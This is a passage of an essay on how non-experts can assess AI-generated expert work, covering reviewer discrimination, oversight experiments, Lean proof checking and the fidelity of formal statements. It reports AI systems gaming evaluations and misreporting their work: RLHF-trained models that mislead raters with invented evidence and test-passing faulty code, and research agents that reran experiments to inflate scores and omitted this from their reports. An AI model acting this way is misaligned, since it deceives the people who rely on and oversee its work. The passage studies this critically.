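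Concern about experts' interests predates AI. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system has no salary or reputation to protect, but the company that sells it has money and a reputation at stake. The system may also be biased itself if its developers trained it to produce answers that people approve of, since people sometimes approve of wrong answers.

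Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice today can't tell whether an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130 is right, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something, even if the novice never learns how they do it. Similarly, a person who can't program can see whether an AI system's repair stopped an app from crashing.

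A track record is most useful when the next task resembles the previous ones. Lotz and Wenzel compare AI agents with laboratory analysers. Technicians validate an analyser against reference samples and needn't check it after each use, because its task is fixed. A research agent gets a different task every time. METR tries to summarise a model's performance across many software tasks as a *time horizon*. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person an hour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one way of treating the data gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reported. METR did not regard any of its figures for the model as robust.

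Track records are scarcest for judgements of importance. Even a novice can see fairly soon whether a program runs, but it may take decades to learn whether a theorem was worth proving. An AI system's developers will probably have replaced it many times before it can build up a record of spotting important results early.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Goldman's formula also applies to human reviewers. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones is a non-discriminating reflector of the system. She passes 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so the accepted answers are still 80% right, the same as without review.

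If she accepts 90% of the right answers but only 60% of the wrong ones, she passes 72 right and 12 wrong, and 86% of the accepted answers are right. In general, if she accepts a proportion a of right answers and b of wrong ones,

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds that any answer is right × a/b

The ratio a/b measures her *discrimination*, or how much more often she accepts good outputs than bad ones. If we assume the same figures as for the two models above, she adds exactly as much as a second AI model that repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes.

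| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no review) | 100% | 80% | 80 |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 74 |
| 90% | 60% | 86% | 80 |
| 90% | 20% | 95% | 88 |

In the last column, a verdict is correct if the reviewer accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The reviewer who lets through 60% of the errors rejects eight wrong answers but also eight right ones, so she gets no more verdicts correct than if she had accepted everything. Her work is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

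As the system improves, the reviewer rejects more right answers for each wrong one caught. If 95 of the 100 answers are right, the same reviewer catches two wrong answers and rejects nine or ten right ones. These rejections are justified only if accepting a wrong answer does nearly five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true in the housing office, since a family that wrongly loses its benefit could lose its home, while rejecting a correct letter means the office overpays for a while. It probably isn't true for a chemist choosing which of many cheap experiments to run.

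The reviewer can't observe any of these figures directly. She knows how many answers she accepts, but she can't work out a and b separately unless someone tells her which answers were right.

### Tests of people overseeing a model

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, a way to measure how well non-experts oversee a model whose ability lies between theirs and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help but without consulting the experts, who then judge how well they did. The method matters because people may soon have to oversee systems whose work no expert can check.

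Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022, and the results were encouraging. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants had a simple strategy: answer the question if you know the answer, and otherwise go with the model. That works as long as people know things the model doesn't. It doesn't require any skill at spotting the model's mistakes, and it will help less as models learn more. (It also doesn't explain the good results on the other set of questions, which were about long reading passages.)

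Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on topics that few participants knew anything about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the researchers told participants that it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each one, they guessed, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model's initial answers. Some participants knew they could earn a bonus for questioning the model well, but this made no measurable difference.

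The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how well people told the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The model's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant, and people still answered correctly in 72 of them. Since overall accuracy was 71%, people must have ended up with the model's answer in about 82% of the cases where it was right and at most 63% of those where it was wrong. Their answers were therefore right more often when they agreed with the model, about 80% of the time, but they abandoned about 100 right answers while correcting 72 wrong ones.

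Even the count of 72 successes somewhat overstates how well people did. In 20 of these conversations, the model had switched to the right answer on its own. In 12 others, people clicked the wrong option by mistake, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 in which they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its responses. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

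In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated the probability of each answer, read a detailed answer by GPT-4, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, before giving a final estimate. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

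Final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, so neither group did better than the model. The research made people more confident in the model's answer, including when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The later participants received an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right, but they too became more confident in wrong answers.

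This could happen with one of the Lojban questions, which asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 explained its choice phrase by phrase, beginning with the words for "At the funeral, I", and the list suggested checking that phrase. Someone who looked it up would find that GPT-4 had translated it correctly and might well trust the rest of the answer more. But both options began with those words and differed only in a later word, which meant "weep" in one and, according to GPT-4, "scream" in the other. Checking the opening would have given the same result whichever option was right, like asking one of Goldman's blind followers whether they agreed.

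A comparison group of ten people answered the questions without AI help. Their average accuracy was also 73%, but individual scores varied far more. Two people scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to prove much, but this is the pattern one would expect if seeing GPT-4's answers moved everyone's accuracy towards its 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones.

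Both models date from 2023, and current ones would get many more of these questions right, so anyone who simply copied their answers would be more accurate. There would also be fewer mistakes to find, and the remaining ones would probably be harder for a layperson to notice. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia's team summarises, similarly found that when people were better than the AI at a task, working together usually beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own.

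### Answers that win approval

These experiments tested models that made ordinary mistakes. Training can also make mistakes harder to see. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce answers that get high ratings. If the raters can't always tell whether an answer is correct, the training rewards answers that convince them, including wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved of more of its answers. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% for the passages and 18% for the programs. The trained model supported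 wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

Such training increases b in the previous calculation. If the reviewer who let through 60% of wrong answers began to let through 80%, the share of accepted answers that were right would fall from 86% to 82%, even though her knowledge and the system's accuracy had not changed.

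The time limits were tight, and companies have since changed how they train models, so the figures from 2024 don't apply to current systems. But the underlying problem remains. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

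Research reports can mislead in subtler ways. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described an Epoch AI test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That method, called SDPO, lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen it. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access.

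Neither method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. The figure was 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from outside the rules of the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Their write-ups made the results look better. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets chance produce a good score. If scores vary randomly around the same average, the best of ten runs will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above it, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only briefly and for some measures, while Sol's left them out.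 Both reports also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

Owen and Bye say these descriptions of the methods weren't directly untrue. A non-expert might therefore check each statement, find nothing false and accept a worthless method. Epoch AI's researchers noticed the omissions because they knew the field and had the agents' full records. They say it is unclear how much of the agents' behaviour was intentional cheating and how much was confusion, and they didn't test whether training on human approval had caused it.

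Newer models were probably trained on the SDPO paper, and their reports had similar faults. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method based on part of SDPO, but its report didn't mention SDPO. A reader unfamiliar with SDPO would have had no reason to doubt that the idea was new.

### Illusions of understanding

A non-expert who has read a clear explanation may also misjudge how much she has understood. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett made this argument about scientists in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), which describes three illusions that AI tools could encourage.

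The *illusion of explanatory depth* is the belief that one understands something more deeply than one does. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Knowing that others understand something can have a similar effect. Sloman and Rabb (2016) told participants about invented natural phenomena, which they claimed to understand better when told that scientists had explained them, even though they hadn't been given the explanation. An AI system that always has an explanation ready might well strengthen this effect.

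Researchers under an *illusion of exploratory breadth* think they are considering every hypothesis worth testing when they are considering only those that suit their tools. Lotz and Wenzel mention that SPARK could build its ideas only from a few types of cell and tissue compartments supplied by an earlier processing step. A pathologist who knows this can see that the system's list of promising features covers only that narrow range, but an oncologist who doesn't might think it covers everything the tissue could show.

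The third is an *illusion of objectivity*, the mistaken belief that an AI tool has no point of view or represents every point of view. A tool's output reflects its developers' choices and the preferences in its training data, such as biologists' liking for familiar ideas.

Messeri and Crockett warned of a risk but did not measure how often AI causes these illusions in working scientists. Hardwig's physicists are a reason not to overstate that risk, because they got reliable results although none of them understood the whole experiment. Incomplete understanding therefore can't be the problem in itself. The physicists knew where their own knowledge stopped and which colleague to ask about the rest. An illusion of understanding is dangerous because it leads people to stop asking. The freelancers in Recchia's second experiment seem to have come close to this, since after 20 minutes of reading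 they were more confident in wrong answers than before.

Rozenblit and Keil's procedure suggests a partial remedy. A reviewer who has to write out how a result works, without looking at the AI's explanation, will at least notice the parts she can't reconstruct. This protects her from overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether the explanation was true.

### When another AI helps

A second AI system may be able to find flaws in an answer that a non-expert would miss. In one proposal, called *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which made the better case. Supporters hope that the true answer will usually be easier to defend.

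The early results were mixed, and the best came from an unusually favourable setting. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested people on stories they couldn't read while two models that had the text argued about the answer. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The models could quote from the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine, so people had some reliable evidence.

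Such studies usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, typically the wrong one half the time. Recchia and colleagues note that anyone who simply trusts such a consultant will do badly. In practice, people use a system that picks the answer it rates as best and is usually right, so trusting it is much harder to beat. When they published in 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten those who just consulted a modern frontier model.

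Their first experiment included a small version of debate. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no clear overall benefit. Those who read the arguments did better than the others when the model's initial answer was wrong. This comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it needs repeating, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) had found a similar pattern when weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones.

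Reading both sides also made people less ready to trust the model in general, and since the model was usually right, their stated probabilities became less accurate. A reviewer should therefore want to see the opposing case when errors are common or very serious. If nearly all the answers are right and mistakes are minor, reading the opposing case may do more harm than good.

Among the first 67 participants in the second experiment, those given the list of points to look up scored slightly lower than those without it. Across the whole experiment, the list made people less inclined to believe GPT-4 when it was right, but no less inclined to believe it when it was wrong. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to help a non-expert. The list may also have distracted people from their own ideas.

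AI critics have weaknesses too. Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited by Recchia's team, found that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they can write a correct one. Critics can also report too many faults, as the AI reviewer of the two rejected papers did. A non-expert given a long list of faults is likely to treat the fatal and trivial ones alike.

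More capable judges may do better. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges won more often when they were stronger models, while stronger debaters made no difference. But Recchia and colleagues observe that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

AI help seems most useful to non-experts when it reduces a dispute to something they can check themselves, such as whether an input makes a program crash or whether a source contains a particular sentence. Lotz and Wenzel describe a decision-support system for cancer care that ties each intermediate step to a named source, so that a doctor can check one step at a time without reconstructing the model's whole line of reasoning. The doctor still has to open each source to see whether it supports the claim. She can learn from a source whether a drug shrank tumours in a trial,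 but not whether the trial was sound.

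## What a machine-checked result leaves for people to judge

A doctor who opens the source behind an AI system's advice can see what a trial found, but she still depends on someone else's opinion of whether the trial was sound. Mathematicians sometimes don't need such an opinion, because a program can confirm every step of a proof written in Lean. A reader who can't follow the argument can then be sure that it is correct, but still has to judge exactly what the program confirmed.

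### How a proof checker works

In Lean, an author writes a statement and an argument for it. The statement uses terms such as "prime" or "zeta function", which the author either defines or takes from Mathlib, a library that the Lean community maintains and experts check by hand. The argument is usually a series of short instructions, such as to use induction or simplify both sides of an equation. Lean expands these into a complete proof that names the rule or earlier theorem behind every step. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules.

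A proof that uses the theorem "every prime greater than 2 is odd" to show that 7 is odd must also prove that 7 is prime and that 7 is greater than 2. The kernel checks that both of these proofs are there and that each one proves exactly what the theorem requires. If either is missing, it rejects the whole proof.

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that once the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, regardless of how anyone found the argument. The author could be a Fields medallist or a language model that made ten thousand bad attempts first. The polished style that misleads human readers has no effect on the kernel.

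A reader still has to trust the kernel, because a bug in it could let a false proof through. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a post-mortem on such a bug in Lean in August 2026. The usual protection is to run the same proof through other kernels written by different people.

She also has to accept the axioms. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as a single object, and the third is a version of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use without hesitation. An author can add further axioms, including one that simply assumes the result, or leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry". Both are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes.

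The definitions cause more trouble. The kernel checks the proof against the statement, but each term in the statement means whatever the code defines it to mean. If the code defines "prime" wrongly, the kernel will check a theorem about the wrong set of numbers.

### A correct theorem about nothing

A machine-checked result has *statement fidelity* if the formal statement that the program checked means the same thing as the claim people care about. A small mistake in the formal statement can make the two differ, as an example about perfect numbers shows.

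A number is perfect if its divisors, apart from the number itself, add up to it. The first two are 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3, and 28. The ancient Greeks studied these numbers, and one of the oldest questions in mathematics is whether any of them is odd. If σ(n) is the sum of all the divisors of n, including n, then n is perfect when σ(n) = 2n.

Now suppose that whoever writes the Lean definition forgets that σ(n) includes n, and defines a perfect number by σ(n) = n. The theorem "no odd number greater than 1 is perfect" then has a very short proof:

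1. Every number n greater than 1 has at least two divisors, 1 and n.
2. So σ(n) is at least n + 1.
3. So σ(n) is never equal to n, and n is not perfect.

Lean would correctly accept this, because the argument is valid. But under this definition no number greater than 1 is perfect, whether odd or even. The theorem has the same wording as the famous claim but has no bearing on it. A simple way to expose the mistake is to try to prove in Lean that 6 is perfect, which is impossible under this definition because σ(6) is 12.

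*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London on the Xena blog, contains a slip in its formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard writes the theorem in two lines of Lean, as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but will reject any attempt to prove it.

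People tend to notice a mistake that makes a statement too strong, because nobody can prove the result, but a mistake that makes it too weak is harder to notice because it makes the proof easier. The second kind is a particular concern when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, since its developers may have trained it by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts.

Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the original claim fairly easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of code. Buzzard mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, whose statement alone relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. To know what it proved, a reader must check about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library,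 and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some errors. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, which includes 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. If the library defined one of these wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to admit groups that don't belong on the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so the existence of a proof wouldn't rule out that kind of error.

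### The October certificates

OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems in its October release. Buzzard counts more broadly and finds at least some Lean code with about 45% of the 722 manuscripts. None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over the wrong sign had any. He suggests asking four questions about such code before relying on it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the claim in the paper?
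2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a version with quietly altered definitions?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Even the second question can be demanding. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile them. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for the proof, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because a program written by an AI could in theory delete his files.

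Of the 290 theorems from the October papers that Buzzard counts as having Lean code, about 38 fail on the first question because the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard still calls an impressive achievement. OpenAI never said that every paper's code proved its main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that the company published some formalisations before they were finished.

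For many of the other papers, nobody had systematically answered all four questions by 12 November, more than a month after the release. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. Anyone with a large enough computer could run the tests on compiling, altered definitions and kernel bugs, but someone who knows the subject has to compare each statement with its paper.

A faithful formal statement and a valid Lean proof don't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates an argument into Lean may repair a gap or take another route, and the kernel will accept the result without recording the change. The theorem is still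 true, but a student who learns the method from the written paper may be learning an argument that nobody has verified.

The latest large release is OpenAI's set of six papers, dated 4 December, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that this goes beyond the theorem Lean accepted.

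Formal checking used to take too much work for these problems to arise often. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from an old rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, formalising the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have required 40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 hours of human work, or about 65 years full-time. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The comparison is rough, because it compares a person's hours with hours on an unspecified amount of hardware, but nobody would have paid for that much human work to check one paper. Now that an AI system can do most of this work, the human effort shifts to reading the statements.

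### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis was a good test of this division of labour. Levent Alpöge's four-page note describes the argument only in fragments. The proof consists of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, with no comments to help a reader. Forshaw and others also gave its length as 250,000 pages, but Antipov (2026), in *Математик Anthropic пошутил на 250 тысяч страниц. Весь мир поверил*, reports that on 23 November Alpöge apologised for the confusion and said the figure had been a joke.

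The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, answers Buzzard's four questions in turn. The first was unusually easy, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. In ordinary notation, it says that

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

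The statement excludes the negative even numbers because they are the known "trivial" zeros, which don't lie on the line. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1 too.

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. To answer the third question, the community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. To answer the fourth, several kernels written in different programming languages checked an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run hidden code.

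Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) notes that Claude, which had helped to find the proof, had also written one of these kernels, con-leche. That kernel's agreement alone might not seem independent. But Lean's official kernel and others written by third parties also accepted the proof, and con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. There is little reason to expect these kernels to share a mistake, as two language models trained on similar text might.

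In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a further check at the University of Waterloo. He compiled every file, and an independent kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on and found no errors. He also published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the check.

People therefore had to read about one line of mathematics to know what the 17 million lines proved about the zeta function. Alpöge also proved a generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. For this result, the release supplied its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what would happen if each clause in them were missing. For example, some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part 0, and the statement excludes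 those zeros by requiring the real part to be greater than 0. With "at least 0" instead, it would be false. The statements express the intended hypothesis, though Maier notes that mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a wider family of functions.

The checks confirmed the hypothesis in about a day. Maier writes that thousands of published theorems had assumed it, and those now hold without that assumption. Their authors didn't need to understand Alpöge's argument to benefit from it.

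### Whether the theory was Yang–Mills theory

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was harder to assess because the company supplied the formal statement as well as the proof. Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts, and physicists now use a quantum version of it to describe the strong force inside atomic nuclei. They calculate with it successfully, but they had no proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions until OpenAI produced one. The Millennium Prize problem also requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and that half was still open in late November.

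OpenAI sent its material to a panel of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the description of the prize problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten, so he was especially well placed to say whether OpenAI had solved the right problem.

The committee spent little effort on the logic. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, committee members Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". According to an earlier statement, dated 3 November, they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal proof agreed with the informal one. They also reviewed whether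 OpenAI had fairly credited earlier work.

The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A different theory might have satisfied it, just as the faulty definition of a perfect number allowed an easy proof about something else. Lean could not have detected this problem, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid. The committee devised stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

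The experts accepted the result, but they found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. A kernel can't check attribution either. Lean lists the library theorems that a proof uses, but if an AI system rebuilds somebody's construction from scratch, the code doesn't show where the idea came from.

The committee had withheld the proof while it worked, which angered many mathematicians. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee put the Lean version on GitHub on 10 November, with part of the material still missing. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues released everything else they held, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems. They still thought a short, fixed delay was valuable, so that people could receive a result together with an account of what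 it establishes, but they concluded that the physics community, not the committee, should decide this.

The Riemann proof is a partial argument against delaying publication. Volunteers were able to check it within a day because Alpöge had published everything at once. But most of the checking was computing, which many people can share. A public release would also have let more physicists look for the weakness in the Yang–Mills theorem, though perhaps only after newspapers had reported that the problem was solved.

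### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted another proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months studying the draft. Within hours, Vakil reported that readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Alpöge's proof was correct, but nobody could read it as they could Masullo's.

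The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, so that other mathematicians can follow it and judge it for themselves. De Toffoli had already given a reason for this in her 2021 article *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, where she argued that even careful mathematicians make mistakes, and that the main function of mathematical justification is to let the community correct them. Masullo's draft fits this account well, because its readers could find the faulty passages and tell the author.

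Lean's kernels catch logical errors far more reliably than readers do, so catching errors is no longer much of a reason to share a proof. The stronger reason is that mathematicians learn more from a proof than that its conclusion is true. They reuse its methods, notice which assumptions it didn't need and explain it to students. Nobody can do these things with an uncommented archive, so on De Toffoli and Duede's view it doesn't do everything a proof should.

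The usual reply is that mathematicians already rely on proofs no individual grasps. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could by hand. Nguyen's example was the classification of finite simple groups, and Hardwig's physicists relied on each other in the same way. If these results count as knowledge, it is hard to see why a proof accepted by several independent kernels should not.

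That reply works as a defence of using the theorem, but it is a weaker defence of leaving the proof as it is. Different people understood different parts of the classification, and Appel and Haken could explain why their cases covered every map. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody could explain the Riemann proof from end to end, including Alpöge, who admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of it. A mathematician who wants to adapt a step in one of those parts may have no colleague to ask.

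A proof can become easier to understand after it is complete, however. Torres recounts that Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how "digested" they were and placed the Riemann proof last. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of that proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and a 300,000-line edition meant to be easier to read. Both prove the same five theorems, and Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed all six kernels he tried.

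Others began to explain the argument in prose. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and links each step to the code. It identifies the main difficulty as one estimate about sums over primes. The rest follows from that estimate by better-understood methods. Rubinstein, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, wrote a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function in the style of classical number theory. Its second version still reduced the hypothesis to 13 unproved assumptions, though the Lean proof doesn't depend on them. Readers of the guide can follow how the argument fits together but must still rely on the machine check for its hardest parts.

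There is also some experimental evidence that people can learn from a machine that surpasses them. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished good lines of play from worse ones. They kept patterns that were teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the program improved after training on positions that illustrated them. They also looked for patterns more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

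Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, then took a test on new positions that used the same ideas. All four improved. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words, so they must have learned something useful from the examples.

The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. Learning is also easier in chess than in research mathematics, because a player can see the recommended move and try again within minutes. Still, the study suggests that people can come to understand some of what a machine discovers beyond human ability. The grandmasters learned because researchers had selected concepts that a weaker player could learn. No one has done the same for most of the October theorems.

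### Where nobody can write a proof

Most AI output outside mathematics can't be formally proved, so people have to use weaker checks. Proof is the strongest check, followed by automated tests, experiments, human opinion, and finally an AI system's own assurance that its work is correct. The lower a check ranks, the more its result depends on noise or on who does the checking.

A programmer can sometimes state what a program should do and prove that it always does it, but the statement must also match what the programmer intended. Suppose a sorting program is required only to produce output in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

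Most programmers rely on tests instead, which show only that the program works on the inputs tested. Tests take little effort and give the same result to everyone who runs them, but an AI system can learn to write programs that pass the tests without doing the job, as happened in Wen and colleagues' study.

People can use experiments to answer questions that computing alone cannot, such as what Claude's newly found enzymes do in a cell. Experiments are slower than computing, and chance affects their results, so Epoch AI's agents could get misleadingly good scores by repeating training runs. An experiment also measures only what its designers chose to measure. For example, a drug that shrinks tumours in a trial may not help patients live longer.

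Human opinion is among the least reliable ways to check a result because even expert reviewers often disagree and forecast results poorly. If a test or an experiment can answer a question, it usually makes sense to run it before asking a panel.

Many questions about importance and action have no stronger check to settle them. An editor can't use Lean to decide whether a theorem deserves space in a journal, and a caseworker can't decide whether to stop a family's payments by testing a housing office's software.

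## When AI systems rank importance and choose what people see

A proof checker's kernel cannot certify that a theorem matters, so readers with several hundred machine-written papers need another way to decide which to read first. Some now use rankings made by language models. To convey the size of OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues reported that its apparent proofs covered 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, noting in brackets that this was the top 500 in the opinion of AIs.

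### Five hundred problems in order

The list is ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), an online directory whose current edition is dated 6 October, the same day as the release. Of its problems, 117 are in number theory and arithmetic geometry, and only eight are in applied and computational mathematics. ProofAtlas judges importance by how significant an answer would be, how central the problem is to its field, how far it reaches into other fields, how famous it is, and what scientific or practical impact an answer might have.

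Language models make the judgements. They compare two problems at a time, and a statistical model combines their choices into scores for a pool of 1,273 problems. The standard model for turning such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

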